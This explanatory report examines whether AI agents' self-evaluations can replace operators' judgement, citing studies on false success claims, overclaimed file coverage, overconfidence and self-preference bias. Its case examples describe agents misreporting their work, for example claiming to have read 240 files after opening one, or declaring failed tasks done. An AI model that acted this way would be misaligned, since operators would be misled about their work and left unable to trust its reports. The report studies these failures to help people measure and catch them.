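# Can an AI agent's assessment of its own work stand in for the operator's satisfaction?

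## What does it mean for an agent's verdict to stand in for the operator's?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a file system, which works through a task in many steps without a person prompting each one. The operator is the person the agent works for, whose judgement of the result counts, and a deliverable is a finished piece of work the operator receives. Many agents check each deliverable before handing it over, using an internal evaluator, which may be the same model, a second model, a written list of criteria or a set of software tests. The agent's verdict is the evaluator's decision on whether the work is finished and good enough. Verdicts arrive far faster than a person can read the work, so people may want to count them in place of the operator's opinion. How far that is justified depends on which of the operator's opinions the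 verdict replaces and what the verdict will be used for.

In *Outcomes*, a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) had one agent write a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars in the United States and a second agent grade it. The grader used a rubric (a list of criteria) that covered seven topics and required a check of every citation. It rejected the first draft because the section on demand charges, the fees utilities charge for peak power use, gave no figure, and because the net loss of the charging company EVgo came from a news article. It rejected the second draft because the new citation led to a press release filed with the regulator, but the rubric required an annual or quarterly report. On the third pass, after about 13 minutes, it returned the result "satisfied", with all seven topics and all six citations passing.

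If the person who ordered the brief sent it back, she would have good reason. The quotation cited for EVgo's $126.7 million loss is a table heading that contains no loss figure. The rubric asked for the company's most recent report, but the brief cites the 2024 report, even though the run took place in May 2026 and listed US companies file every quarter. She may also have wanted something the rubric didn't cover, such as a recommendation. "Satisfied" described how well the brief met the rubric, and no reader took part in the loop.

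### How an agent checks its own work

In *Self-Refine* (2023), an early version of the loop, a single language model writes an output, writes feedback on it and revises it, repeating the last two steps until the output meets a stopping condition. Current products use the same basic loop. In Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the grader examines the work each time the agent finishes a turn. The loop ends if the result is "satisfied". If the result is "needs revision", the agent receives the grader's explanation and tries again, up to a cap of three rounds by default and twenty at most.

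The verdict therefore also decides when the loop stops. A grader that is too strict causes an extra round, as Nowicki and Bhat point out, while one that is too lenient ends the loop with the bad version still in place. Work leaves the loop when it passes or runs out of attempts, so the faults that survive in approved work are the ones the evaluator missed or excused. An evaluator may look more reliable on first drafts, where many faults are easy to see, than it is on the versions that reach the operator.

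Internal evaluators differ in who judges and what evidence the judge can see. In the simplest arrangement, the agent judges its work in the same conversation in which it did the work. The blog post *The Autonomous Execution Convergence* (2026) describes OpenAI's coding agent Codex this way, with one model planning, executing and verifying inside one context window (the text a model can take in at once). The user supplies a completion condition, which according to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* covers what should be true at the end, how to check it and which constraints must stay intact. The agent can see the full history of the task when it judges, including its reasons for any shortcuts it took.

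A fresh conversation removes that history. The grader of the charging brief ran on the same model as the writer, with the same tools, but saw only the rubric and the finished file. It isn't settled whether this helps. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, and compared reviewers' findings with the planted errors, without any operator's judgment. Reviewers in a fresh session found 27.1% of the errors, and a single review in the original session found 28.3%. Song had claimed an advantage for the fresh session in the paper's first version, but withdrew that claim after discarding one run with unverifiable records. Song still claims that a fresh review beats a second review in the same session.

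Some systems hand the decision to a different model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a goal command that sends the user's condition and the conversation so far to a smaller, faster model, which decides whether the goal is met, not yet met or impossible. Anthropic notes that this evaluator runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what the working agent has already put into the conversation. If the agent never ran the relevant test, the evaluator cannot run it.

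Executable tests take opinion out of the final step. A script checks that the program compiles, that a file has the required columns or that a function returns the right values, and it gives the same result every time. But it checks only what someone has decided to test, and that someone may not be the operator. A developer at Anthropic, writing about coding agents that run for hours, describes an evaluator that clicked through the finished application in a browser as a user would. Before each stage of the build, the working agent and the evaluator agreed on what "done" would mean. One stage had 27 criteria, based on a specification that a third agent had expanded from a single sentence by the developer.

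### Four quantities

The agent's verdict can differ from three other assessments of the work. Satisfaction at delivery is the operator's judgement on first receiving the work. The considered judgement is what the operator thinks after checking or using it. Task success is whether the work reached the required end state, established without asking the agent or the operator, for example by querying a database or running hidden tests.

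An evaluator can approve work that fails when the fault lies outside what it examined. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-line fix to the software behind OpenLibrary, a book catalogue. A reviewing agent found the fix plausible and gave it an 85% chance of working. The fix failed because another part of the program still dropped the new field from its response.

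An agent's verdict can differ from the operator's satisfaction at delivery because of taste. The Anthropic developer also ran a loop of this kind on web design, with 5 to 15 rounds of grading and revision. The scores generally rose, but the developer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The verdict can also differ from the operator's considered judgement simply because the evaluator lacks a sense the operator has. When the same developer had the agents build a music program, the model that tested it could not hear.

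An operator's satisfaction at delivery can differ from their considered judgement because they use the product in between. When the developer first opened a video game maker that a single agent had built, it looked as expected. When they tried to play a game, the characters appeared on the screen but nothing responded to the controls. A rating recorded at the first screen would have been the opposite of one recorded ten minutes later, even though the software was the same.

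*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured both of these judgements and task success on the same runs. Nine models carried out 74 tasks on websites, a checker scored the outcome, and a language model playing the user rated its satisfaction. On tasks that changed something on a site, the simulated user rated again after seeing what had changed. Of 800 such runs that the checker failed, the user considered the task done in 56% at delivery and in 27% after looking. Looking brought the user's view closer to the recorded outcome, but the two should not always agree. One simulated user had asked to confirm a fixed price before any offer went out. The agent stopped before sending the offer, and the checker recorded a failure, but the user gave five points out of five. Conversely, of 646 runs that fulfilled every requirement for a user with a distinct personality, 25.9% received a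 rating of three or lower.

These figures show that the quantities can differ, but they are weak evidence of how often they differ for real people. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that, on a request for a logo and banner for a video channel, a simulated user approved about equally of an agent that delivered the image files and one that delivered only prompts for making them. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a language model rated the experience of dealing with an agent more generously than people who had dealt with it, but judged task success more strictly than they did. Human ratings can also differ from task success, which raises the question of whether the operator's satisfaction is a sound standard.

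The operator's considered judgement is the natural one for an agent's verdict to stand in for, because the operator acts on it. A false approval therefore occurs when the agent approves a deliverable that the operator rejects after consideration.

### Measuring the evaluator's errors

Suppose an operator would accept 600 of 1,000 deliverables after checking them properly. The evaluator approves 95% of those 600 and 60% of the other 400. These numbers are invented, but they are a reasonable illustration of a lenient evaluator that passes nearly all good work and most bad work.

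| | Operator would accept | Operator would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator approves | 570 | 240 | 810 |
| Evaluator rejects | 30 | 160 | 190 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The evaluator's sensitivity is the share of acceptable work that it approves, here 95%. Its specificity is the share of unacceptable work that it rejects, here 40%. The base rate is the share of all work that the operator would accept, here 60%. The false approval share is the share of approved work that the operator would reject, here 240 out of 810, or 29.6%.

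An agent that reported its own approvals would claim 81% acceptable work where the truth is 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) traces this kind of bias to the two error rates. The reported share adds the good work correctly approved to the bad work wrongly approved:

reported share = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

With the numbers above, that is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.81.

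Simple agreement overstates how well the evaluator's verdict can stand in for the operator's. The two agree on 730 of the 1,000 deliverables, but approving everything would give agreement on 600. The evaluator's rejections are more reliable than its approvals, with 84% of rejections being right (160 of 190) compared with 70% of approvals.

The false approval share depends on the work as well as on the evaluator. On easier tasks, where the operator would accept 90% of the work, 60 of the same evaluator's 915 approvals are false, or 6.6%. On harder tasks, where the operator would accept 30%, 420 of its 705 approvals are false, or close to 60%. The false approval share on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to the share on another, even if sensitivity and specificity carry over, which they may not.

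Many evaluators give a score or a probability instead of a yes or no, and these can also be measured by calibration and AUC (area under the curve). Scores are calibrated if they match how often the operator accepts the work, so that the operator accepts about 80% of the deliverables scored at 80%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen good deliverable scores above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 is perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The yes-or-no evaluator in the table has an AUC of 0.675.

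An evaluator can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 software tasks, then asked each model, in a separate reviewing role, how likely the finished repairs were to be correct, and compared these estimates with the actual results. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but its actual success rate was 35%. Its AUC was 0.58, with a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.70, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. A standard statistical rescaling of the estimates cut the calibration error, the average gap between stated and actual frequency, from 0.42 to 0.01. This kind of rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so it cannot raise the AUC. The rescaled estimates correctly imply that about a third of the repairs work, but they are still nearly useless for identifying the ones that do.

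### Three uses for a stand-in

Whether such an evaluator is good enough depends on its use. A developer choosing between two versions of an agent needs only to know which is better, and the evaluator can rank them correctly even if it gets both acceptance rates wrong. Suppose the evaluator from the table also judges a weaker agent, and the operator would accept 500 of that agent's 1,000 deliverables. The evaluator approves 475 of the good ones and 300 of the bad ones, for a total of 775. It still ranks the better agent first, by 81% to 77.5%, although it shrinks the true gap of ten points to three and a half. (The gap shrinks by a factor of sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.35.) But this ranking depends on the evaluator having similar error rates for both agents. If it approves 70% of the weaker agent's bad work, perhaps because that agent's mistakes look more plausible, the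 total rises to 825 and the evaluator ranks the weaker agent first.

For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats comparing models and estimating one model's accuracy as separate tasks with different needs for human-checked data, and warns that a modest remaining bias can reverse the order of two nearly tied models. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, found such reversals when they compared a language model's scores for customer-service conversations with a largely automatic check on whether the customer's task had succeeded. The customers were simulated, and an outside judge, not the agents themselves, scored the conversations. Across 25 agent configurations, the two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' success rates were within ten points of each other, the judge scored the worse agent higher 31% of the time,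 compared with less than 1% for pairs further apart. The interval around the 31% figure is wide, from about 12% to 50%.

The agents a developer compares usually differ only slightly in how well they satisfy operators. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared user satisfaction across versions of a software agent and found a difference of 3.1% between versions with and without a planning step, and of 5.9% and 7.8% between underlying models. If an agent's verdict is to replace the operator's in choosing the next version, it has to detect differences of that size. To show that it can, a developer needs operator judgements on several agents, including some that are close in operator satisfaction.

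If the verdicts are used instead to estimate the share of acceptable work, wrong approvals and wrong rejections have to cancel out. Approving 60% of the 1,000 deliverables in the table at random would give exactly the right share, although 40% of the approvals would be wrong. The evaluator in the table judges individual deliverables much more accurately than random approval would, but its estimate of 81% is too high because its 240 wrong approvals outnumber its 30 wrong rejections. The operator can correct this estimate by judging a random sample of the work, and for this use it does not matter that the evaluator still errs on particular items.

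When a verdict decides whether a single deliverable may skip review, the operator needs to know what share of approvals are false, for this kind of work and at the cut-off in use, and weigh that share against the harm a bad deliverable could do if nobody reads it. A rate that is tolerable for a first draft may be far too high for a payment. The verdicts of the judge that Bodhwani and colleagues tested were informative, but 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had still failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations.

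Kaddour and colleagues had this use in mind for their reviewing agents, in which repairs with high estimates would be accepted automatically and those with low estimates would go to a person. Under their standard review prompt, 72% of the estimates for failed repairs were 0.7 or higher. A prompt that told the reviewer to look for bugs first lowered this to 45%, so a cut-off of 0.7 would still have let nearly half of the failures through without human review.

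## How often do agents report success on work that falls short?

Most agents report on finished work in a closing message, not with a probability. The message says, for example, that the refund has gone through or that the agent has reviewed every file, and readers usually accept it as the final judgment of the work. Researchers have checked these messages for two kinds of error. A false success is a claim of completion that the recorded state of the system contradicts, such as a reported refund that is missing from the database. Overclaiming is reporting work that the agent's own log shows it did not do, such as reviewing a file it never opened. Published rates of these errors range from 3% to over 80%, partly because the studies divide by different totals.

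### Claims compared with the end state

Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the recorded end state on two sets of test tasks that involved no operator. The first set, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A language model plays the customer, the agent changes records through software tools, and a program compares the final records with those a correct run would leave. Advani took 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The agents failed in 1,730 of them.

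To sort these failures, Advani searched each agent's last message for set phrases. A message with wording such as "successfully" or "all set", and no admission of trouble, counted as a false success. If the agent said it was unable to do something, or was transferring the customer to a human, the message counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of wording, or neither, counted as ambiguous. Human labels matched 91.5% of the automatic ones in a sample of 200 that excluded the ambiguous cases.

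False successes made up 45% to 48% of failed runs in the airline and retail tasks, and 3% in telecom. But a person reading a closing message doesn't yet know whether the run failed, so the share of all runs, or of all claims of success, is more useful to her. Of the 9,876 runs, 616 (6.2%) ended in a false success. The rate was roughly one run in ten in airline and retail, and about one in 250 in telecom. If every successful run also closed with a claim of success, about 7% of all claims of success were false.

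False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Advani found that the Qwen model's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked, without checks that it had. Because these percentages are shares of each model's failures, a model with a higher percentage could still mislead fewer customers if it fails less often.

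In telecom, unlike the other two domains, the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently. Advani hypothesizes that this check may reduce false success. However, telecom is the only domain with such a check, it had 15 false successes, and it differs from the other domains in other ways.

The second set of tasks, AppWorld, covers personal apps for email, payments, shopping and music. When an agent finishes, it can write "success" or "fail" into a status field. This is close to a verdict in the sense used here, and nobody has to interpret the agent's prose to get it. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, so Advani excluded them, along with runs that ended without a status. In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent wrote "success".

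Since all 1,879 runs were failures, this figure doesn't measure how often a reported success was false, but Advani's counts allow that calculation. Agents with the two remaining designs reported success 2,014 times, and about 71% of those reports were false. That is ten times the rate on tau2-bench. The 71% is a poor guide to agents in use in 2026, because the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) date from 2023 and 2024. They also failed most of these tasks, which by itself raises the share of success reports that are false.

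### Can software catch a false success?

Advani also tested whether another language model could pick out the false successes by reading the run. Five models, each with five different prompts, judged a sample of about 200 tau2-bench runs split almost evenly between false and real successes. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message deleted, reached an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the actions a correct run should contain, didn't help.

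Tone affected the judges' ratings. Among failed runs, they rated those with a confident ending as more complete than those that admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a small test, GPT-4o rewrote the last message of some honest failures in a confident style and left every action unchanged. Two judges each changed their answer on 11 of 45 runs. But tone can't fully explain the judges' errors, because deleting the closing message raised Sonnet's AUC only from 0.58 to 0.64. Even without the confident ending, the judges mostly missed that the recorded actions did not produce the requested result.

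On AppWorld the best judge scored 0.54, and Advani concludes that judges mistook long sequences of actions for completed work. This result is much weaker than it looks, because all 200 runs had failed and the test compared those where the agent falsely claimed success with those where it admitted failure. A perfect judge would have called every run incomplete and scored exactly 0.5.

Simple text classifiers did better. They count the words and word pairs in a run, give more weight to rarer ones, and learn which are associated with false success. On tasks not seen in training, they reached an AUC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. They also ran more than 3,000 times faster than a call to a judge.

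The AppWorld figure has the same flaw as the judges' score. It measures how well the classifier separates false successes from admitted failures, which the status field already shows. The 0.83 is more relevant because it measures how well the classifier separates false successes from real ones, but part of it probably comes from recognising the domain. Telecom supplied 44% of the successful runs and only 2% of the false successes, so a program that only detected telecom conversations would reach an AUC of about 0.71. When Advani trained a classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUC fell below 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83.

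Advani also reports that, when a person reviews the most suspicious tenth of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the precision Advani gives for each implies that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs and about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect detector that flagged a tenth of the runs could catch only about 22% of them. The classifier may still be the better cheap filter, but its advantage is smaller than the difference between 72% and 13%, and half of the runs it flagged at that setting were false alarms.

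### Claims compared with the agent's own log

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' final reports with the logs of their actions, because a system's end state can't show whether a reviewer read what it was supposed to read. Its test suite, OverclaimBench, contains five review tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a check of infrastructure code, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a vetting of mathematical proofs, and a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog. Each task has 100 to 519 files to cover and one to four serious defects that the researchers planted.

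They computed file coverage without using a model. For each file, they listed the lines that appear in no other file of the task. A program then searched everything the agent's tools had returned during the run and counted a file as touched if any of its unique lines appeared, whether the agent had opened the file, searched across many files or printed them in bulk. A file name in a directory listing did not count. Reads by subagents, which a main agent can start for part of the work, counted in full. The standard is lenient because an agent that saw one unique line of a long file got credit for the whole file.

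When an agent had left files untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's final report with the list of those files and classified the report as disclosing the gap, not mentioning it, or claiming a full review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two misleading, though only the false claim is overclaiming in the strict sense. Repeating the classification eight times gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of the runs, so the classifications were consistent, though not necessarily correct.

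In 67.9% of 1,140 runs across twelve models, agents left at least one file untouched. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading: 52.8% falsely claimed full coverage, and 27.5% did not mention the gap. Of all runs, 55% were misleading and 36% falsely claimed full coverage.

In one of the proof reviews, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 files, reported that it had read all 240 in full, and found none of the three planted errors. An omission can be harder to spot than a false claim. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not mention the 85 modules it had not read. An agent can disclose such gaps, as Claude Opus 5 did in one run when it listed the 74 proofs it had read line by line and named the unread ones as the main gap in its report.

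The table gives the results of Smyth and colleagues for each model. The first four columns of figures are percentages of all runs.

| Model | Touched every file | Disclosed the gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
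| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |

No model did best on every measure. Grok-4.6 seldom claimed a full review it hadn't done, but in more than half of its runs it didn't mention that its review was incomplete. Claude Fable 5 touched every file more often than any other model, yet it falsely claimed a full review in 39% of runs. Gemini has 40 runs, compared with 100 for each of the other models, because it refused the three code tasks. Results also varied widely between tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

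Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that disclosed their gaps missed the most, 76.8%, so these figures don't show that the false claim itself makes a review worse. Detection depended on whether the agent had seen the evidence. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the relevant lines had reached them and 1.8% of the time otherwise. When a run discloses its gaps, though, the operator knows where to look.

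Smyth and colleagues then tested whether delegating work to subagents would help, and concluded that it improves coverage but not honesty. Six Claude and GPT models repeated the five tasks, with 600 runs in which they were told to use subagents and 600 in which they were told to do everything themselves. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%.

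Delegation made each incomplete review less likely to come with a warning, but it also cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. Across all the reviews an operator would receive, the number of misleading reports therefore fell from 276 to 183 out of 600.

The rates come from demanding reviews and should not be applied to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues used large, interconnected collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. No operator judged the reviews. An operator who wanted only the most urgent problems might not care whether the agent had covered every file, but she would presumably care if it falsely claimed to have done so.

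### Reports in real coding sessions

Evidence from ordinary work comes mostly from software developers who publish their conversations with coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 such sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected, and a second pass discarded those the conversation didn't support. Of the remaining 16,118 episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, such as calling unfinished work done. Human experts reviewed a sample of 200 episodes and confirmed 93% as real breakdowns.

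The 22.58% is a share of complaints, or about 3,640 episodes, so developers visibly objected to a false report in at most 18% of sessions, and in fewer if some sessions had several. The share was higher for agents in a command-line terminal (26.66%) than for those in a code editor (20.36%). It also grew over time, although the overall rate of complaints fell. These figures leave out developers who believed a false report, or who noticed it and fixed the code without complaining.

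In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful claims without relying on complaints. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues had used, and took one report from each session that had one. For each of the 435 reports that described work, one researcher compared the claims with the conversation and the agent's actions up to that point, and another checked the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record could establish. By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

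This is probably the most useful figure for an operator deciding whether to believe the next report, because it is a share of reports and doesn't depend on anyone complaining. It is still rough, because the sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, and Yang and colleagues describe the rate as a property of their sample, not of the whole collection. An unfaithful claim also doesn't always matter much. For example, one agent correctly created four new tasks but then reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten.

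Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims from cases that Tang and colleagues had marked as inaccurate self-reporting, keeping only cases where a user challenged the agent and the agent admitted the error. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved; 13.3% misreported a number, an action or the result of a check; 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation; and 8.3% credited real work or evidence to the wrong file, feature or version. Some claims belong to more than one group. Errors that are hard to notice are likely to be underrepresented, since users had to notice an error for it to be included.

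In one case of overstated success, a developer asked an agent to resolve conflicts in a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result to a server and reported "Done". The developer replied that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent had merged and tested the changes as it reported, but it had pushed them to the project's main repository, while the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy. It discovered this after checking the settings and pushing again under another name, which changed nothing. The conflicts disappeared once it pushed to the contributor's copy.

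Users needed a median of three further messages, and a mean of 4.3, to settle problems of this kind. They expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages about these problems, compared with 18% of messages sampled from other sessions. The 18% is only a rough baseline, since broken software annoys people even when the agent reports it honestly.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into claims and checks each against the record of the work, guided by the four groups of error. On 2,356 claims from the sampled reports, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when given a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

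These results are far better than those of Advani's judges, but differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap. Advani asked for a single verdict on whether a whole job had succeeded, while FaithDetector checked whether particular statements matched a record it was given. FaithDetector also used a much newer model. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, and the score leaves out claims that nobody extracted from the reports. A model that is good at checking reports against the log may still be poor at judging whether the work is good.

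### What the developers' own documents report

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how a new model behaved in testing before release, and some of the 2026 cards cover false claims of completion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It states that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. This finding comes from an automated audit of the model's behaviour in test conversations, not from customers' judgements.

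Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores false completion claims in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. They also note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company blog post about Anthropic's June card, reports second-hand that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work at a rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39% of runs. The tests differ, so both figures can be right, and a large improvement on one kind of report does not guarantee honest reports on another. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Smyth and colleagues recount that after o3 made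 false claims about its own actions, the company trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks. On long but possible tasks, the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

### False reports and wrong verdicts

An agent can accurately report what it did and still be wrong about whether it worked. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tried to repair a program whose database tables were missing. The agent added commands to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The routine meant to run the commands was discarding them all because each began with a comment. The reviewing agent that found the faulty OpenLibrary fix plausible also misjudged the effect of a change.

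OverclaimBench measures only false reports, since it compares what the agent said it had read with what it had read and doesn't assess the quality of the review. Yang and colleagues count both a miscounted list and a conclusion that went beyond the evidence, as in the database case. Advani's measure can't separate false reports from misjudged work. If an agent cancels the wrong booking and then confirms the cancellation, it has misjudged its work without inventing an action, but the run still counts as a false success because the database check fails and the message sounds confident.

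The two errors need different checks. An automated check can find a false report by comparing it with the existing log, and FaithDetector suggests that this can work well. A wrong verdict may agree with everything in the log, so finding it requires gathering new evidence, for example by running the program under the conditions the user cares about or by asking the user.

The rate of false reports may also differ from the rate of false approvals, where an agent approves work that the operator would reject. In another case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent said it had added an explanatory pop-up in seven places when it had missed one. The developer might well keep that work and ask for the missing pop-up. She might also reject work that the agent reported truthfully. The share of agent-approved work that operators would reject could therefore be higher or lower than the 37% of reports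 that contained an unfaithful claim, and none of these studies measured that share.

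## Why does an agent's evaluator approve work it should reject?

At least five things can lead an evaluator to approve bad work. Models overestimate how likely a piece of work is to succeed, and they rate work more generously when they have just produced it. A second model often makes the same mistakes as the first. Training can reward an agent for work that only looks finished. And the operator may want something that nobody wrote down. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

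### Overconfidence

Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to estimate success before, during and after software tasks. These agents could read and search the code, but they couldn't run the tests that decided whether a repair had succeeded. No operator judged the repairs. The table gives approximate averages.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after it | Predicted after it, when told to find bugs |
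|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All three models greatly overestimated their success rates, even when the prompt told the reviewer to look for bugs. How much they overestimated depends on the difficulty of the tasks, which needed changes to about four files on average. If GPT-5.2-Codex had succeeded 75% of the time, its average estimate of 73% would have been about right.

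Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, and the other two models' confidence also fell. The drop was about as large in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so it doesn't show that the models had noticed trouble. A system that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones.

Seeing the finished repair didn't help either. Estimates made beforehand distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, with AUCs of 0.62 and 0.58 for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. None of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair draws attention away from what makes the task hard. In one task, on the web browser qutebrowser, the agent estimating beforehand gave the repair a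 45% chance of success, because the repair needed the exact name of a setting that the agent had no way to look up. The agent reviewing the finished repair thought the logic seemed sound and gave it 82%, but the repair failed.

### Leniency towards its own work

A model might also rate a repair too highly because it wrote the repair itself. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for this by keeping the work the same and changing where it appeared in the conversation. In the code-correctness part, models wrote patches (proposed code changes) for real bug reports and rated them from 0 to 10. The project's tests showed which patches worked.

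The study used three designs. In the same-turn design, the model writes a patch and rates it in a single response. In the previous-turn design, the patch appears as the model's earlier answer, and the user asks the model to rate it. In the fresh-context design, the patch is in the user's first message of a new conversation, with no sign of who wrote it.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in the fresh context, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn design and 0.89 in the same-turn design, so the chance of ranking a failing patch above a working one rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%, respectively. The ratings rose mostly for failing patches. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUC stayed at 0.99 even in the designs that presented the patch as Claude's own.

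Telling a model that it wrote the work has little effect. In a test where models rated how risky insecure patches were, rather than how correct, each patch was shown in a fresh conversation and labelled "your own", labelled "another model's" or left unlabelled. The choice of label typically changed a model's average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The bias seems to occur only when the model did generate the text and the text appears where the model's own answers do. Khullar and colleagues don't know the underlying cause, and giving a model more room to reason did not reliably reduce the effect. They found similar leniency when models judged the security risks of their own code and actions.

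Developers often test an evaluator on a fixed set of examples that other people or models wrote. The bias toward the agent's own work largely disappears on these examples, so the evaluator looks more reliable in testing than it will be inside the agent's loop.

An agent's leniency towards its own work doesn't explain most of the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found. Their reviewing agents also judged each repair in a fresh conversation, but their AUCs were only 0.51 to 0.58. Their tasks were probably harder to judge, and we shouldn't expect fresh reviews in general to reach an AUC of 0.99.

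Kaddour and colleagues also ran a small test, with 25 repairs in each group, in which GPT and Gemini estimated how likely their own and each other's repairs were to succeed. GPT gave its own repairs a 74% chance and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's 91% and its own 72%. The researchers read GPT's estimates as self-preference, but GPT's repairs may have been better. Both models rated them about 20 points higher, and GPT succeeded more often on the full set of tasks.

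*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence of self-preference. Models graded answers against the written criteria of HealthBench, a set of health questions. They tended to overrate their own answers, although Llama models showed no strong tendency to do so. The bias was larger on criteria that describe a fault, and comparatively small on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. Grading with a rubric instead of by overall impression therefore doesn't remove the bias when the criteria call for judgement.

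### Errors that maker and checker share

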